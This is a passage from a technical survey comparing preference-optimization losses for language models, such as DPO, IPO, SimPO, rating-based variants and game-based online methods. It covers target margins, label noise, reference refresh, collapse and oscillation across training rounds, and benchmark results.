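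A mismatch of units may explain more. TPO-S applies its loss to per-token averages, but Xu and colleagues define the gap as a difference of sums. If 832 is a sum, it amounts to 4.6 per token for 180-token responses, while the stopping point is about 29 per token. To reach that point, training would have to make the rejected response's typical token trillions of times less probable relative to the chosen one's. If so, the models were still far from the stopping point when training ended.

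The runs also do not show whether smoothing keeps the gap bounded. Without smoothing, the gap passed 500 and kept growing, but three of the five smoothed runs also ended above 500. Accuracy was between 49% and 52% at every ε, so the choice of ε had little effect on it.

On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, TPO-S scored 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points higher than SimPO across three models. Xu and colleagues list a margin of 1.0 for SimPO and 0.5 for TPO-S, so smoothing may not account for the whole gain. Adding smoothing to DPO lowered the score on all three models, by about one point on average. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so its gap can reach a stopping point of a few dozen.

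Their other design, TPO-H, uses the Huber loss, which supplied the capped weight in the earlier two-pair example. For a target t and a width k, it is

(t − a)²/(2k) if a is within k of the target, and |t − a| − k/2 otherwise

The update weight is (t − a)/k, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. When k is large, the loss is IPO's parabola, up to scale. As k shrinks, the loss approaches the absolute error |t − a|, which pushes at full strength on both sides of the target. Xu and colleagues compare this limit to a hinge, although a hinge pushes on only one side. When a pair is well past its target, TPO-H therefore pushes it back much more strongly than TPO-S does. TPO-H scored 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on IFEval, but the difference is too small to tell whether the stronger push matters.

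### Targets from ratings and rewards

Using the same target gap for every pair causes conflicts because gaps add up along a ranking. Score differences also add up this way, so several methods use a scorer to set each pair's target. Let d be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.

In ODPO, the offset Δ grows with this difference. The simplest rule makes it proportional to d, and Viano and colleagues arrive at that rule by adding the rating to the RLHF objective as a second reward. They call the result Rating DPO, or RDPO:

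RDPO: −log σ(βh − (β/β₁)d)

A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. With the paper's settings of β = β₁ = 0.1, a rating difference of 2 sets the margin at a gap of 20. If the labels are unanimous, training keeps widening the gap beyond 20, as it would with any logistic loss with a margin.

The same change to IPO gives RIPO:

RIPO: (βh − (β/β₁)d − ½)²

Its target gap is 1/(2β) + d/β₁, where d is the difference in ratings. The first term is IPO's constant, so the conflict between targets shrinks but doesn't disappear. For example, if three responses have ratings one point apart and β = β₁ = 0.1, the target is 15 for each neighboring pair and 25 for the outer pair, even though the two neighboring gaps add up to 30.

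Distilled DPO removes the constant and fits the gap directly to the rating difference:

Distilled DPO: (βh − d)²

Regression can fit all the target gaps at once if each gap is the difference between two items' scores. REBEL uses this kind of regression in reinforcement learning, with differences in reward as the targets.

Viano and colleagues also combine Distilled DPO with ordinary DPO. Their ML-RDPO assumes that rating differences have normally distributed errors with variance V:

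ML-RDPO: −log σ(βh) + (βh − d)²/(2V)

In this form, pairs without ratings can still contribute through the first term. On Mistral 7B, ML-RDPO beat DPO even when only half of the training pairs had ratings.

### When the scorer is wrong

Suppose the true reward difference between two responses is 1 and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, so 73% of labels favor the better response. The table shows the value of βh that minimizes each loss when the scorer is correct, when it scores the responses equally, and when it reverses their order.

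| Loss | d = 1 | d = 0 | d = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (no scorer) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RDPO, β₁ = β | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| RDPO, β₁ = β/4 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| RIPO, β₁ = β | 1.23 | 0.23 | −0.77 |
| Distilled DPO | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ML-RDPO, V = 0.01 | 1 | 0.002 | −0.995 |

RDPO adds the rating to the gap implied by the labels, so correct ratings make the gap larger than either source alone would. A reversed rating cancels the labels at β₁ = β and outweighs them at β₁ = β/4. Distilled DPO reproduces the scorer's mistake because it doesn't use the labels. ML-RDPO does nearly the same at V = 0.01, the value Viano and colleagues chose for their experiments, because its rating term is then so strong that the labels can move βh by at most 0.01.

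The calculation for RDPO agrees with experiments in which Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in 10% or 30% of the training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B. At β₁ = 1/40, performance fell quickly as they swapped more pairs, while at β₁ = 1/10 it barely changed.

They also prove that RDPO's error is at most on the order of the smaller of DPO's error and the scorer's error. The potential gain is large, because the known bound for DPO grows exponentially with the range of rewards. But the proof sets β₁ to β times the ratio of the scorer's error to DPO's error, and a developer usually knows neither error. In their experiments, they tried five values of β₁ on one model and reused the best one on two others.

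### Reweighting pairs with a reward model

*Margin Adaptive DPO* first trains a reward model on the preference data, then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight instead of subtracting an offset:

MADPO: −w(d)·log σ(βh), with w(d) = σ(c·d)/σ(d)

The factor c is above 1 when the reward model assigns a pair a small reward difference and below 1 when the difference is large. If labels occur in the proportions that the reward model predicts, these weights move the best value of βh from d to c·d. The target is therefore larger than under DPO for close pairs and smaller for easy ones.

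With a single label, an inaccurate reward model can change the size of a pair's update but not its direction. If the reward model agrees with the label, the weight is always between one half and two. If it strongly disagrees, the weight can become very large. With d = −10 and c = 0.5, the formula gives a weight of about 147, so one mislabeled pair could dominate a batch. The method therefore sets w = 1 whenever d is below a negative cutoff, which prevented training from collapsing in a test with adversarial labels.

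As a side effect, the cutoff can remove most of the intended damping on easy pairs. For example, when d = 3, the reward model predicts that 4.7% of labels will favor the worse response. With c = 0.5 and no cutoff, the weights would lower the best βh from 3 to 1.5. With a cutoff at −2, the minority labels keep their full weight while the majority labels lose some, so the best βh only falls to 2.8.

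The paper's experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on TL;DR summaries. MADPO's win rate was about 5 percentage points higher than its strongest competitor's at standard sampling temperatures, and 11.3 points higher when sampling was more random.

### Targets from the model being trained

A scorer isn't always available. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, set each pair's margin from the lead that the model currently gives the chosen response. Let m be that lead, which is βh for DPO and βa for SimPO. Their method, γ-PO, uses the loss

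γ-PO: −log σ(m − γᵢ)

and chooses the margins γᵢ to make this loss small, with a penalty on how unevenly the total margin is spread across pairs. Pairs with a large lead get a larger margin and ambiguous pairs get a smaller one, on the view that a small lead often indicates a doubtful label.

Here the model itself is the scorer, so its mistakes can persist. Mislabeled pairs and correctly labeled but difficult pairs both have a small or negative lead, so γ-PO reduces the push on both. ODPO with an accurate external scorer would still push hard on a difficult pair if the responses differed greatly in quality.

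The method raised Qwen2.5 7B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.1% to 39.0% when applied to SimPO. Sun and colleagues built the training pairs by using a reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. These pairs should contain fewer doubtful labels than typical human comparisons, so the gain may not come from handling noise.

The γ-PO paper also describes the method as adaptive label smoothing, with more smoothing for ambiguous pairs. Its formula chooses ε to make the values of the two losses equal, which gives the wrong sign for a pair already in the right order. If the lead and the usual margin are both 1, lowering the margin by 0.1 corresponds to ε = −0.035. Training follows the slopes of the losses, and matching those gives ε = 0.018, which fits the paper's description. The resemblance is only local, because label smoothing has a stopping point,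 while γ-PO's weight is positive at any lead.

### Should the margin be as large as possible?

Mohri and Zhong advise setting the margin as large as optimization stability permits. Write Φ for the loss before the shift. A misranked pair has a shifted loss of at least Φ(−γ), so

share of misranked pairs ≤ average loss / Φ(−γ)

A larger γ raises the denominator, but it also raises the loss if the model can't achieve such a large lead. For the logistic loss, they estimate that the best margin is

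γ ≈ K + (1/β)·log(e/(βK))

where K is the largest lead the model can produce and e is how far its loss is above the minimum. The advice follows because language models can produce very large leads. But the formula also recommends a smaller margin as training improves. With K = 100 and β = 0.1, it gives 54 when e = 0.1 and 31 when e = 0.01.

The bound also omits the effect of a large margin when raters disagree. The table shows the best value of βh for the loss −log σ(βh − γ), assuming the margin applies regardless of which response a label favors.

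| Margin γ | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% favor the chosen response | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| 90% favor the chosen response | 2.2 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 12.1 |

Without a margin, the stronger preference produces a gap 11 times as large as the weaker preference does. With a margin of γ = 10, the gap is only 1.4 times as large, because the logistic loss is nearly a straight line over most of this range and acts like a hinge loss.

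A larger margin also makes uneven comparison counts more harmful. In the earlier example with four responses, C overtakes B early in DPO training, while all comparisons still have about equal weight in the gradient. The larger margin makes this phase last longer.

Mohri and Zhong's own experiments do not support very large margins. They tuned SimPO by grid search on held-out data, which selected a margin of γ = 0.7. Their own method, SA-DPO, makes each margin proportional to the distance between the two responses' text embeddings, and they scaled these margins to average 0.7 as well. On the most ambiguous fifth of UltraFeedback test pairs, ranking accuracy was 59% with DPO, 65% with SimPO and 70% with SA-DPO. Unlike SimPO, SA-DPO also keeps the reference model, so how the margins are distributed may explain only part of the difference between those two methods.

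Distance is also an imperfect measure of how much two responses differ in quality. Two arithmetic solutions that differ in one digit are close together even if only one is correct, and two equally good essays can be far apart.

SA-DPO's small margins are supposed to stop a model from exaggerating differences between near-synonyms. Mohri and Zhong tested this on 100 pairs of almost identical responses. DPO's loss stalled at 0.17, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. They attribute the stall to DPO enforcing a margin, but DPO has no margin. The model's scaled gap was 1.7 with DPO and 6.3 with SA-DPO, so SA-DPO separated the near-synonyms far more.

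There is little evidence on how large the gap should be. On AIME problems, Xu and colleagues found the highest accuracy at gaps of roughly 10 to 30 and lower accuracy at larger gaps. The correlation between gap and accuracy was 0.13, so the gap alone is a weak predictor of whether a model answers correctly.

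## When the trained model supplies the next comparisons

Many developers repeat preference training for several rounds. They sample new responses from the current model, collect new labels and train again, often with the current model as the new reference. The result of one round then determines which responses raters compare next and where the next gap starts.

Chen, He and colleagues, who proved the one-round results on sampling, also model this loop for IPO. They assume that every round reaches IPO's exact minimum. The log-probability of response k after round t + 1 is then

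log π_{t+1}(k) = α·log π_t(k) + (1 − α)·log π_ref(k) + w_k/τ + a constant

The degree of reference refresh, α, runs from 0, where every round uses the original reference model, to 1, where the current model replaces it. The average win rate w_k depends on the on-policy share λ, which is the share of opponents that come from the current model. The rest come from a fixed distribution. The update strength is 1/τ, which equals twice the target gap c.

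### How a finite target adds up

Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and a share p of raters favors A. A's average win rate exceeds B's by p − ½ whatever the mix of opponents, so λ has no effect. If G is the total gap since the original reference model, each round changes it to

G_{t+1} = αG_t + (2p − 1)c

If the labels are unanimous, τ = 0.1 and two responses, A and B, start out equally probable, the first round raises the log-probability gap between them from 0 to 5. With full refresh, the second and third rounds each use the previous round's model as the reference, so each adds another 5. The odds of A against B rise from 1:1 to 148:1, then 22,000:1, then 3.3 million:1.

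| Refresh α | Total gap after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.5 | 13.6 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | none |

The growth would not show up in a log of the training loss, because with full refresh, h restarts at zero in every round and ends at 5, and the loss falls from 25 to 0 each time. Weak preferences also add up. A 60% majority adds 1 to the gap per round, so five rounds produce the same gap that unanimous labels produce in one.

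Refreshing the reference also has a benefit. For the pair with a reference raw gap of −8, a perfect fit to a target of 5 raises the gap to −3, and a second round with the refreshed reference raises it to +2. With a fixed reference, the gap would stay at −3 however many rounds followed.

Errors also persist, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that bias from noisy preferences passes into later rounds through the refreshed reference. If the labels on a pair are all wrong in round 1 and all correct in round 2, a fixed reference gives a final gap of 5, the same as training on round 2 alone. With full refresh, round 2 adds 5 to the gap of −5 left by round 1, so the final gap is 0.

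### Collapse onto one response

Chen, He and colleagues prove that full refresh with more than two responses leads to collapse when preferences are strongly transitive and each response does strictly better than the next against at least one opponent. The probability of the best response then approaches one. This happens because each response has a higher average win rate than the next, whichever opponents are sampled most often, so every round widens the gap between each response and the next. The fixed part of the sampling distribution keeps these increases from shrinking to zero.

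With partial refresh, the gaps stop growing. Setting π_{t+1} equal to π_t in the update shows that the total gap between two responses ends at

(difference in average win rate)/(τ(1 − α))

Win rates differ by at most one, so this gap cannot exceed 2c/(1 − α). Every response keeps a nonzero probability, but as α approaches 1 the model can come arbitrarily close to giving only one response.

The theorem also lists λ among the factors that strengthen collapse. The update doesn't support this, since λ cancels when there are two responses. In the paper's simulations, a higher λ slightly raised the final entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability.

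### Oscillation when preferences form a cycle

Now suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70% to 30%.

| Share favoring the row over the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |

By symmetry, a model that gives each of the three responses a third of the time will keep doing so after the update. The next table shows what happens when the model starts slightly away from that point, with τ = 0.1, full refresh and only on-policy samples.

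| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 17% | 30% | 53% |
| 5 | 11% | 77% | 12% |
| 8 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 11 | 13% | 0.06% | 87% |

When the model mostly produces A, C has the highest average win rate because it beats A. The model therefore shifts to C, then to B, then back to A, and the swings grow.

Chen, He and colleagues derive when this happens. If each majority is ½ + a and the reference model and fixed sampling distribution are uniform, each round multiplies a small deviation from the center by

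√(α² + (λa/τ)²/3)

while also rotating it. The model oscillates if this factor exceeds 1. With full refresh it always does, for any positive λ and any finite τ. In the example it is 1.53. Without any refresh it is still 1.15, because the updates are so strong. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 it is 0.76, and the model spirals in to the center.

### A condition that guarantees convergence

For any preferences, the model converges to a single limit from any starting point if

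α + (λ/(2τ))·‖P − ½‖ < 1

where ‖P − ½‖ is the most by which the matrix of preferences, with ½ subtracted from each entry, can stretch a vector. The norm is 0.35 for the cycle above. At α = λ = 0.5, the condition then requires τ above 0.17, although the center is already stable against small deviations at τ = 0.1.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of responses n grows, because the norm can be as large as (n − 1)/2. With 1,000 responses, λ = 0.5 and no refresh, the worst case requires τ above 125, which means a target gap below 0.004. Training can also converge to a nearly collapsed model. With λ = 0, the condition holds for any α below 1, but at α = 0.9 the unanimous pair ends with a gap of 50.

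### Simulations on HelpSteer, and what carries over to DPO

To test the theorems, Chen, He and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of 35,331 responses that people scored on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. They formed 7,497 sets of four responses to the same prompt. For each pair in a set, they picked one attribute at random and used the logistic function to turn the difference in scores into a preference. This gave 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 with a cycle. They applied the update 3,000 times to each matrix, with λ = 0.5.

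On the transitive matrices, raising α or λ/τ drove the final entropy to nearly zero. On the cyclic matrices, raising either one made the swings larger on average, with wide variation between matrices. Estimating each preference from only five simulated comparisons did not change the main patterns.

The cycles are weaker evidence about people than the paper implies. They come from switching attributes between pairs, and even so fewer than 2% of the sets have one. The paper also reports lasting oscillation in an illustrative run at α = 0.9 and λ/τ = 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Linearizing the update for that run's matrix shows deviations shrinking by at least 9% per round, so the oscillation should fade within a few dozen rounds.

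Like IPO, DPO oscillates at any β when full refresh is combined with cyclic preferences, and it collapses under strongly transitive preferences. For two responses, full refresh adds DPO's best gap for the pair in every round, which is 13.9 for an 80% majority at β = 0.1. In the condition for oscillation, the term with λ is 16 times as large as IPO's at β = τ. The logistic curve has a slope of ¼ near an even split, so a small difference in win rate produces a gap four times as large as IPO's at β = τ. DPO at β = 0.4 is therefore about as prone to oscillate as IPO at τ = 0.1.

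In the DPO simulations, the size of the swings depended mostly on β and λ and hardly on α. The theorem that guarantees stability for DPO is too strict to be useful in practice. With four responses, uniform fixed sampling, λ = 0.5 and no refresh, it requires β above 128.

### Refreshing the reference in real networks

Refreshing looks better in experiments with language models. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) kept the comparisons fixed and updated only the reference during training. The "hard" version copies the current model into the reference at regular intervals, and the "soft" version blends the two models' parameters at every step. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B, where the hard version copied the model every 32 steps.

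| Starting model | Loss | Fixed reference | Soft refresh | Hard refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Base | DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Instruct | IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Instruct | DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |

The fixed-reference scores come from the SimPO paper, and the new runs copied its setup, so variation between training runs may explain some of the difference. On Arena-Hard, IPO on the base model improved only from 17.8% to 19.4% and 21.1%. Soft refresh also did worse than ordinary IPO at summarization on the two larger Pythia models, losing about 48% of comparisons and winning 39%.

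Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that refreshing the reference model helps because DPO's loss surface flattens as the gap h grows. Resetting h to zero makes the gradient larger again. The models trained this way moved further from the starting model, as the theory predicts, but at the same KL divergence, GPT-4 rated their responses higher than those of models trained without refreshing. This doesn't contradict the collapse theorem, which describes how concentrated the model becomes after many rounds, not how good its answers are.

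### Smaller steps and a permanent anchor

Of the three controls, only keeping some of the original reference in the mixture bounds the total gap. With full refresh, a smaller target c only delays collapse, since halving c doubles the number of rounds needed to reach a given gap. A developer who plans a fixed number of rounds could set c to the intended total gap divided by that number, but would then have to stop after the last planned round. Under cyclic preferences, lowering λ or raising τ can restore stability only if α is below 1.

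### Online IPO

Game-based methods keep the original reference and change the opponent the model is trained to beat. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced online IPO, which draws both responses from the current model and labels them with a trained preference model. It keeps IPO's loss, and the gradient is zero only when the model matches IPO's exact solution with average win rates measured against the model itself.

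Such a model is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two language models. Each player's score is its win rate against the other, minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference, plus τ times its opponent's KL divergence from the reference. At the equilibrium, neither player can raise its score by changing its own responses.

Drawing comparisons from the model being trained can restore a majority winner that ordinary IPO ranks second. In the earlier example, 51% of raters favor A over each of B and C, and 99% favor B over C. With uniform sampling and τ = 0.05, ordinary IPO puts B ahead of A by 3.1. With online IPO and a uniform reference, the model produces A about 54% of the time, B 46% and C less than 1%. A leads because the model rarely produces C, so B's large advantage over C has little effect on the loss. At τ = 0.1, the model still produces C often enough to keep B slightly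 ahead.

Online DPO does not generally have this equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues show that, for two responses, online DPO and online IPO agree only when raters are evenly split. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize articles, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO's summaries won 61% of comparisons against online DPO's and 61% against those from an online hinge loss on h. IPO-MD, a variant that mixes the reference model into the sampling, performed about the same as online IPO.

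An equilibrium is useful only if training reaches it. Under the 70% cycle with τ = 0.1, fully solving each round against the latest model spirals outward, as the factor of 1.15 showed. A partial step of size η instead gives

log π_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)·log π_t + ητ·log π_ref + η·w + a constant

This has the form of Chen, He and colleagues' update, where η is the update strength and α = 1 − ητ. A full step has η = 10. At η = 2 the factor is 0.83, so the model spirals inward to the same equilibrium.

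### EGPO

When τ is small, the anchor is weak and even short steps can spiral outward. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) addresses this by computing each step twice. The first computation uses win rates against the current model to produce a provisional model. The second starts again from the current model but uses win rates against the provisional one, so the update accounts for how the opponent is changing.

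For example, in the 70% cycle without any regularization, an ordinary step at η = 1 moves the model 0.7% further from the center, while an EGPO step moves it 0.7% closer.

For exact updates on n possible responses, with η at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ KL(π*‖π_0)·(1 − ητ)^T

where π* is the equilibrium and T the number of updates. The result applies to the final model and not only to an average of all the models along the way, which would be impractical to store. Noisy estimates of the win rates don't slow the convergence, but they leave a remaining error proportional to the variance of the noise.

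Zhou and colleagues implement both computations as gradient steps on an online IPO loss. For a pair y and y′, a rater compares each with a third response from the current or provisional model. The difference between the two verdicts, divided by τ, is the target gap. The theory requires y and y′ to be drawn uniformly from all responses, most of which would be gibberish. In practice, Zhou and colleagues sampled from the current model at a high temperature, restricted to its ten most probable tokens at each position.

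They trained Gemma 2 2B on safety-related prompts for ten epochs, using another fine-tuned Gemma model as the rater.

| Method | Best win rate against the reference model | EGPO's win rate against the method |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 72.8% | 56–58% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 53–56% |
| Magnetic preference optimization | 71.9% | 51–53% |
| EGPO | 77.4% | |

Nash-MD and magnetic preference optimization also seek the equilibrium. The same Gemma rater supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the scores measure success at the game, not human approval. The head-to-head results contain no cycle among the trained models, so the experiment doesn't test EGPO's main theoretical advantage. Each EGPO update also needs two gradient computations.

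### From tables of responses to language models

The theorems assume that each response has its own adjustable score. In a language model, responses share parameters, so training on one pair also changes the scores of others. Chen, He and colleagues also assume that every round reaches its minimum. Xu and colleagues' IPO runs often missed a target of 5 in a single round, so repeated rounds may add much less, or more, than the formula predicts.

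EGPO's guarantee depends on the number of possible responses. At τ = 0.1 and the largest allowed step, halving the bound takes about 49 updates with three responses and 14,000 with a thousand. A language model can produce far more than a thousand responses, but the Gemma experiment shows that training can be useful before the bound becomes small.

Real pipelines also get comparisons only for the responses they sample. In the cycle example, B's probability is 0.06% after round 11, but the update still uses B's exact win rate, so B can recover later. In a sample of 1,000 responses from that model, B would appear less than once on average. Without comparisons involving B, the new data would not directly raise its probability.

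## How the losses compare in experiments

According to *ConfPO* (2025), SimPO improves on DPO on standard benchmarks, while IPO, SLiC and several other variants show no consistent advantage over DPO. IPO has performed better than DPO in some experiments, worse in others and equally well in others. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the target gap and the length of training.

### Curvature and coverage

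In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) argue for the squared loss on theoretical grounds, based on its curvature, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the gap. A strongly curved loss rises quickly on both sides of its minimum, so a nearly minimal loss implies a nearly correct gap.

If the expected loss on a pair is 0.001 above its minimum, the gap h is within 0.06 of its best value under the squared loss (βh − 1)² with β = 0.5. Under DPO with β = 0.1 and a best gap of 73, the same excess loss allows a gap anywhere from about 60 to 97, because the logistic curve is almost flat there.

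Their theorem bounds the KL divergence between the trained model π and a benchmark model π*, which has the best possible gap on every pair:

KL(π*‖π) ≤ √(L/κ) + √(CL/κ) + ½e^R · CL/κ

Here L is how far the average loss is above its minimum, κ is the curvature, and R is an upper limit on the size of the gaps. C measures how well the data cover the responses that π* gives. If π* gives no response more than ten times as often as the data do, C = 10 is enough.

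At the end of training, the average gap was 73 with DPO and 4.7 with the squared loss. The curvature at those gaps was 0.0000066 for DPO and 0.5 for the squared loss. The paper lists 0.00066 and 2, which are the curvatures with respect to βh. With L = 0.001 and C = 1, the bound is about 10³³ for DPO and 0.2 for the squared loss. The DPO bound is too loose to predict the error, and both bounds are too low because they use the average gap, while the theorem requires the largest.

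The theorem also assumes that one model can have the best gap on every pair. This is possible under Bradley–Terry preferences for DPO but generally not for IPO, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic. The benchmark π* also differs between losses, so a tighter bound for IPO means training gets closer to IPO's own optimum, which may be a worse model than DPO's.

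### Long training and over-optimization

They tested the argument by training T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, on the TL;DR summaries for 20,000 steps, with 32 pairs per step. They ran both DPO and the squared loss with and without a reference model, and used a small KL penalty in every run. For each loss, they tried β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. DPO did best at 0.1, while changing β made no significant difference to the results with the squared loss.

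Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared each model's summaries with those of the starting model. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, quality improved at a similar rate at first and then stayed near its peak. Both losses lowered the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, but the fall was much steeper with the logistic loss. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this fall caused the collapse, although they did not test that directly.

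IPO clearly did better over the whole run, but stopping DPO at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse. The judge's instructions also specified "very short and high quality summaries", so some of the measured difference may be due to summary length.

Quality that rises and then falls is typical of over-optimization, in which a model keeps improving on an imperfect measure of quality while its actual quality gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this in RLHF by using one reward model in place of human raters and training a second on its labels. They could then optimize against the second model while tracking the scores given by the first.

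DPO and IPO have no separate reward model, but they can still over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimization with DPO, IPO and SLiC in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, at several levels of KL divergence. A finite target gap therefore does not reliably prevent over-optimization, even though the squared loss was stable in the T5 experiment.

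### IPO with its default target

Xu and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, where IPO scored lower than both DPO and SimPO. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed for each loss, averaged over five random seeds.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63.1 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.8 | 59.7 | 60.6 | 60.9 |
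| Ministral 3 8B | 70.3 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 73.9 |

On IFEval, IPO scores 0.9 to 1.6 points lower than DPO, a difference of two to three standard errors on each model. IFEval does not use an AI judge, so judge bias cannot explain the difference.

IPO also had lower ranking accuracy. On UltraFeedback, it scored 43% to 45%, compared with 45% to 55% for DPO and 51% to 60% for SimPO. This measure favors SimPO, which has no reference model. With IPO, a target of 5 is too small to correct most pairs that the reference model misranks.

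Another of their experiments supports this explanation. On mathematics pairs with the DeepSeek model, DPO reached 50% accuracy with a fixed reference model and 73% when they refreshed the reference every 200 steps, close to SimPO's 75%. The fixed reference therefore accounts for most of the gap between DPO and SimPO on these pairs.

The differences between losses also shrank when preference training followed standard supervised fine-tuning. On the DeepSeek model, IPO and DPO both scored 49.0% and SimPO scored 49.2%. On Ministral, IPO scored 47.0%, DPO 48.0% and SimPO 51.2%.

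All these IPO runs used the default τ = 0.1. Xu and colleagues varied τ in a separate experiment but measured only the gap. Their benchmark results are therefore evidence against IPO with a target of 5, but don't show how well it does with a larger one.

### Comparisons with tuned settings

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned each loss separately. For most methods, they tried at least six values of β and several learning rates. The whole study took about 651 GPU-days. They summed log-probabilities over tokens for DPO and IPO and averaged them for SimPO, as in the original methods. The table gives win rates in percent.

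| Test | Starting model | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Llama 3.2 3B | 35.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 21.5 |

GPT-4o judged 500 summaries per model on TL;DR, so neighboring scores in the first row differ by a single summary. The Arena-Hard scores have overlapping margins of error of about two points. On Mistral 7B, the ranking depended on the benchmark. IPO had the highest length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of eight methods, at 24.5%, while SimPO scored highest on Arena-Hard, at 22.3% compared with 15.9% for IPO.

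For all three models, the best IPO targets were 100 on TL;DR and 500 on UltraFeedback, far above the default. With a target of 500, few pairs are likely to overshoot in one pass through the data, so the squared loss rarely pushes correct pairs back together. At that target, the squared loss is also very similar to the tuned DPO loss. The next table shows the update weight relative to its value at h = 0, with the settings tuned for Llama 3.1 8B in the last two rows.

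| Loss | h = 10 | h = 50 | h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, target 5 | −1 | −9 | −19 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |
| IPO, target 500 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| DPO, β = 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The near-tie on Llama 3.1 8B is therefore unsurprising. For the same reason, the result provides little evidence about IPO with a small target, where the failures specific to a target gap occur.

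Training length helps explain why the two TL;DR experiments differ. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one pass over 73,396 pairs. At 32 pairs per step, this would be about 2,300 steps, close to where DPO peaked in the T5 experiment. A small target mainly limits how much the model learns when training stops that early, but in a run nine times as long it also protects against overoptimization.

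Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference between losses that depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores and losses that treat each response separately. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, the four gap-based losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and the four that treat responses separately scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. Cal-DPO, one of the lower-scoring group, reached only 15.2%, although it includes a separate squared target for each response, as SPPO does. They suggest that the losses in this group use some of a model's capacity to shift all scores for a prompt instead of correcting difficult pairs. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of loss did about equally well.

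### Does IPO resist wrong labels?

Xu and colleagues describe IPO as robust to noise, but their own evidence for this is that its gap stays small, not that its models remain good. There is a sound argument for the claim when errors are random. If a share ε of labels is flipped, the expected IPO loss on a pair is

(1 − ε)(h − c)² + ε(h + c)² = (h − (1 − 2ε)c)² + a constant

This is the ordinary IPO loss with a smaller target. On average, flipping 20% of the labels has exactly the same effect as lowering the target from 5 to 3, even in a network where pairs share parameters. But if errors are more common on some pairs than others, the targets shrink by different factors and can conflict.

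Relative to the initial push, a wrong label changes the push on a pair by the same amount under IPO and DPO at every gap, even though IPO's push has no upper limit. For example, at a gap of 10 with a target of 5, IPO gives a correctly labeled pair a weight of −1 and a mislabeled pair a weight of −3, where the initial weight is 1 and negative weights narrow the gap. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the weights are 0.54 and −1.46. The wrong label changes the weight by 2 in both cases.

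The losses differ more when a model trains on the same wrong label many times and has enough capacity to memorize it, because only IPO limits how strongly the model can favor the worse response.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) compares DPO, IPO and SLiC directly. Im and Li assume that the model's internal representations of prompts form two clusters, one for each correct answer, and that training is short. They prove that if the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error on new pairs stays close to zero for noise levels ε up to just below 50%. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so 40% noise requires about 16 times as many as 10%.

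High curvature is a disadvantage in this theorem because the guarantee lasts only while all pairs have similar update weights, which lets the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. As a function of βh, the squared loss has eight times the maximum curvature of the logistic loss, so at the same β its guarantee covers an eighth of the training time. Its initial updates are twice as strong, which partly makes up for the shorter time.

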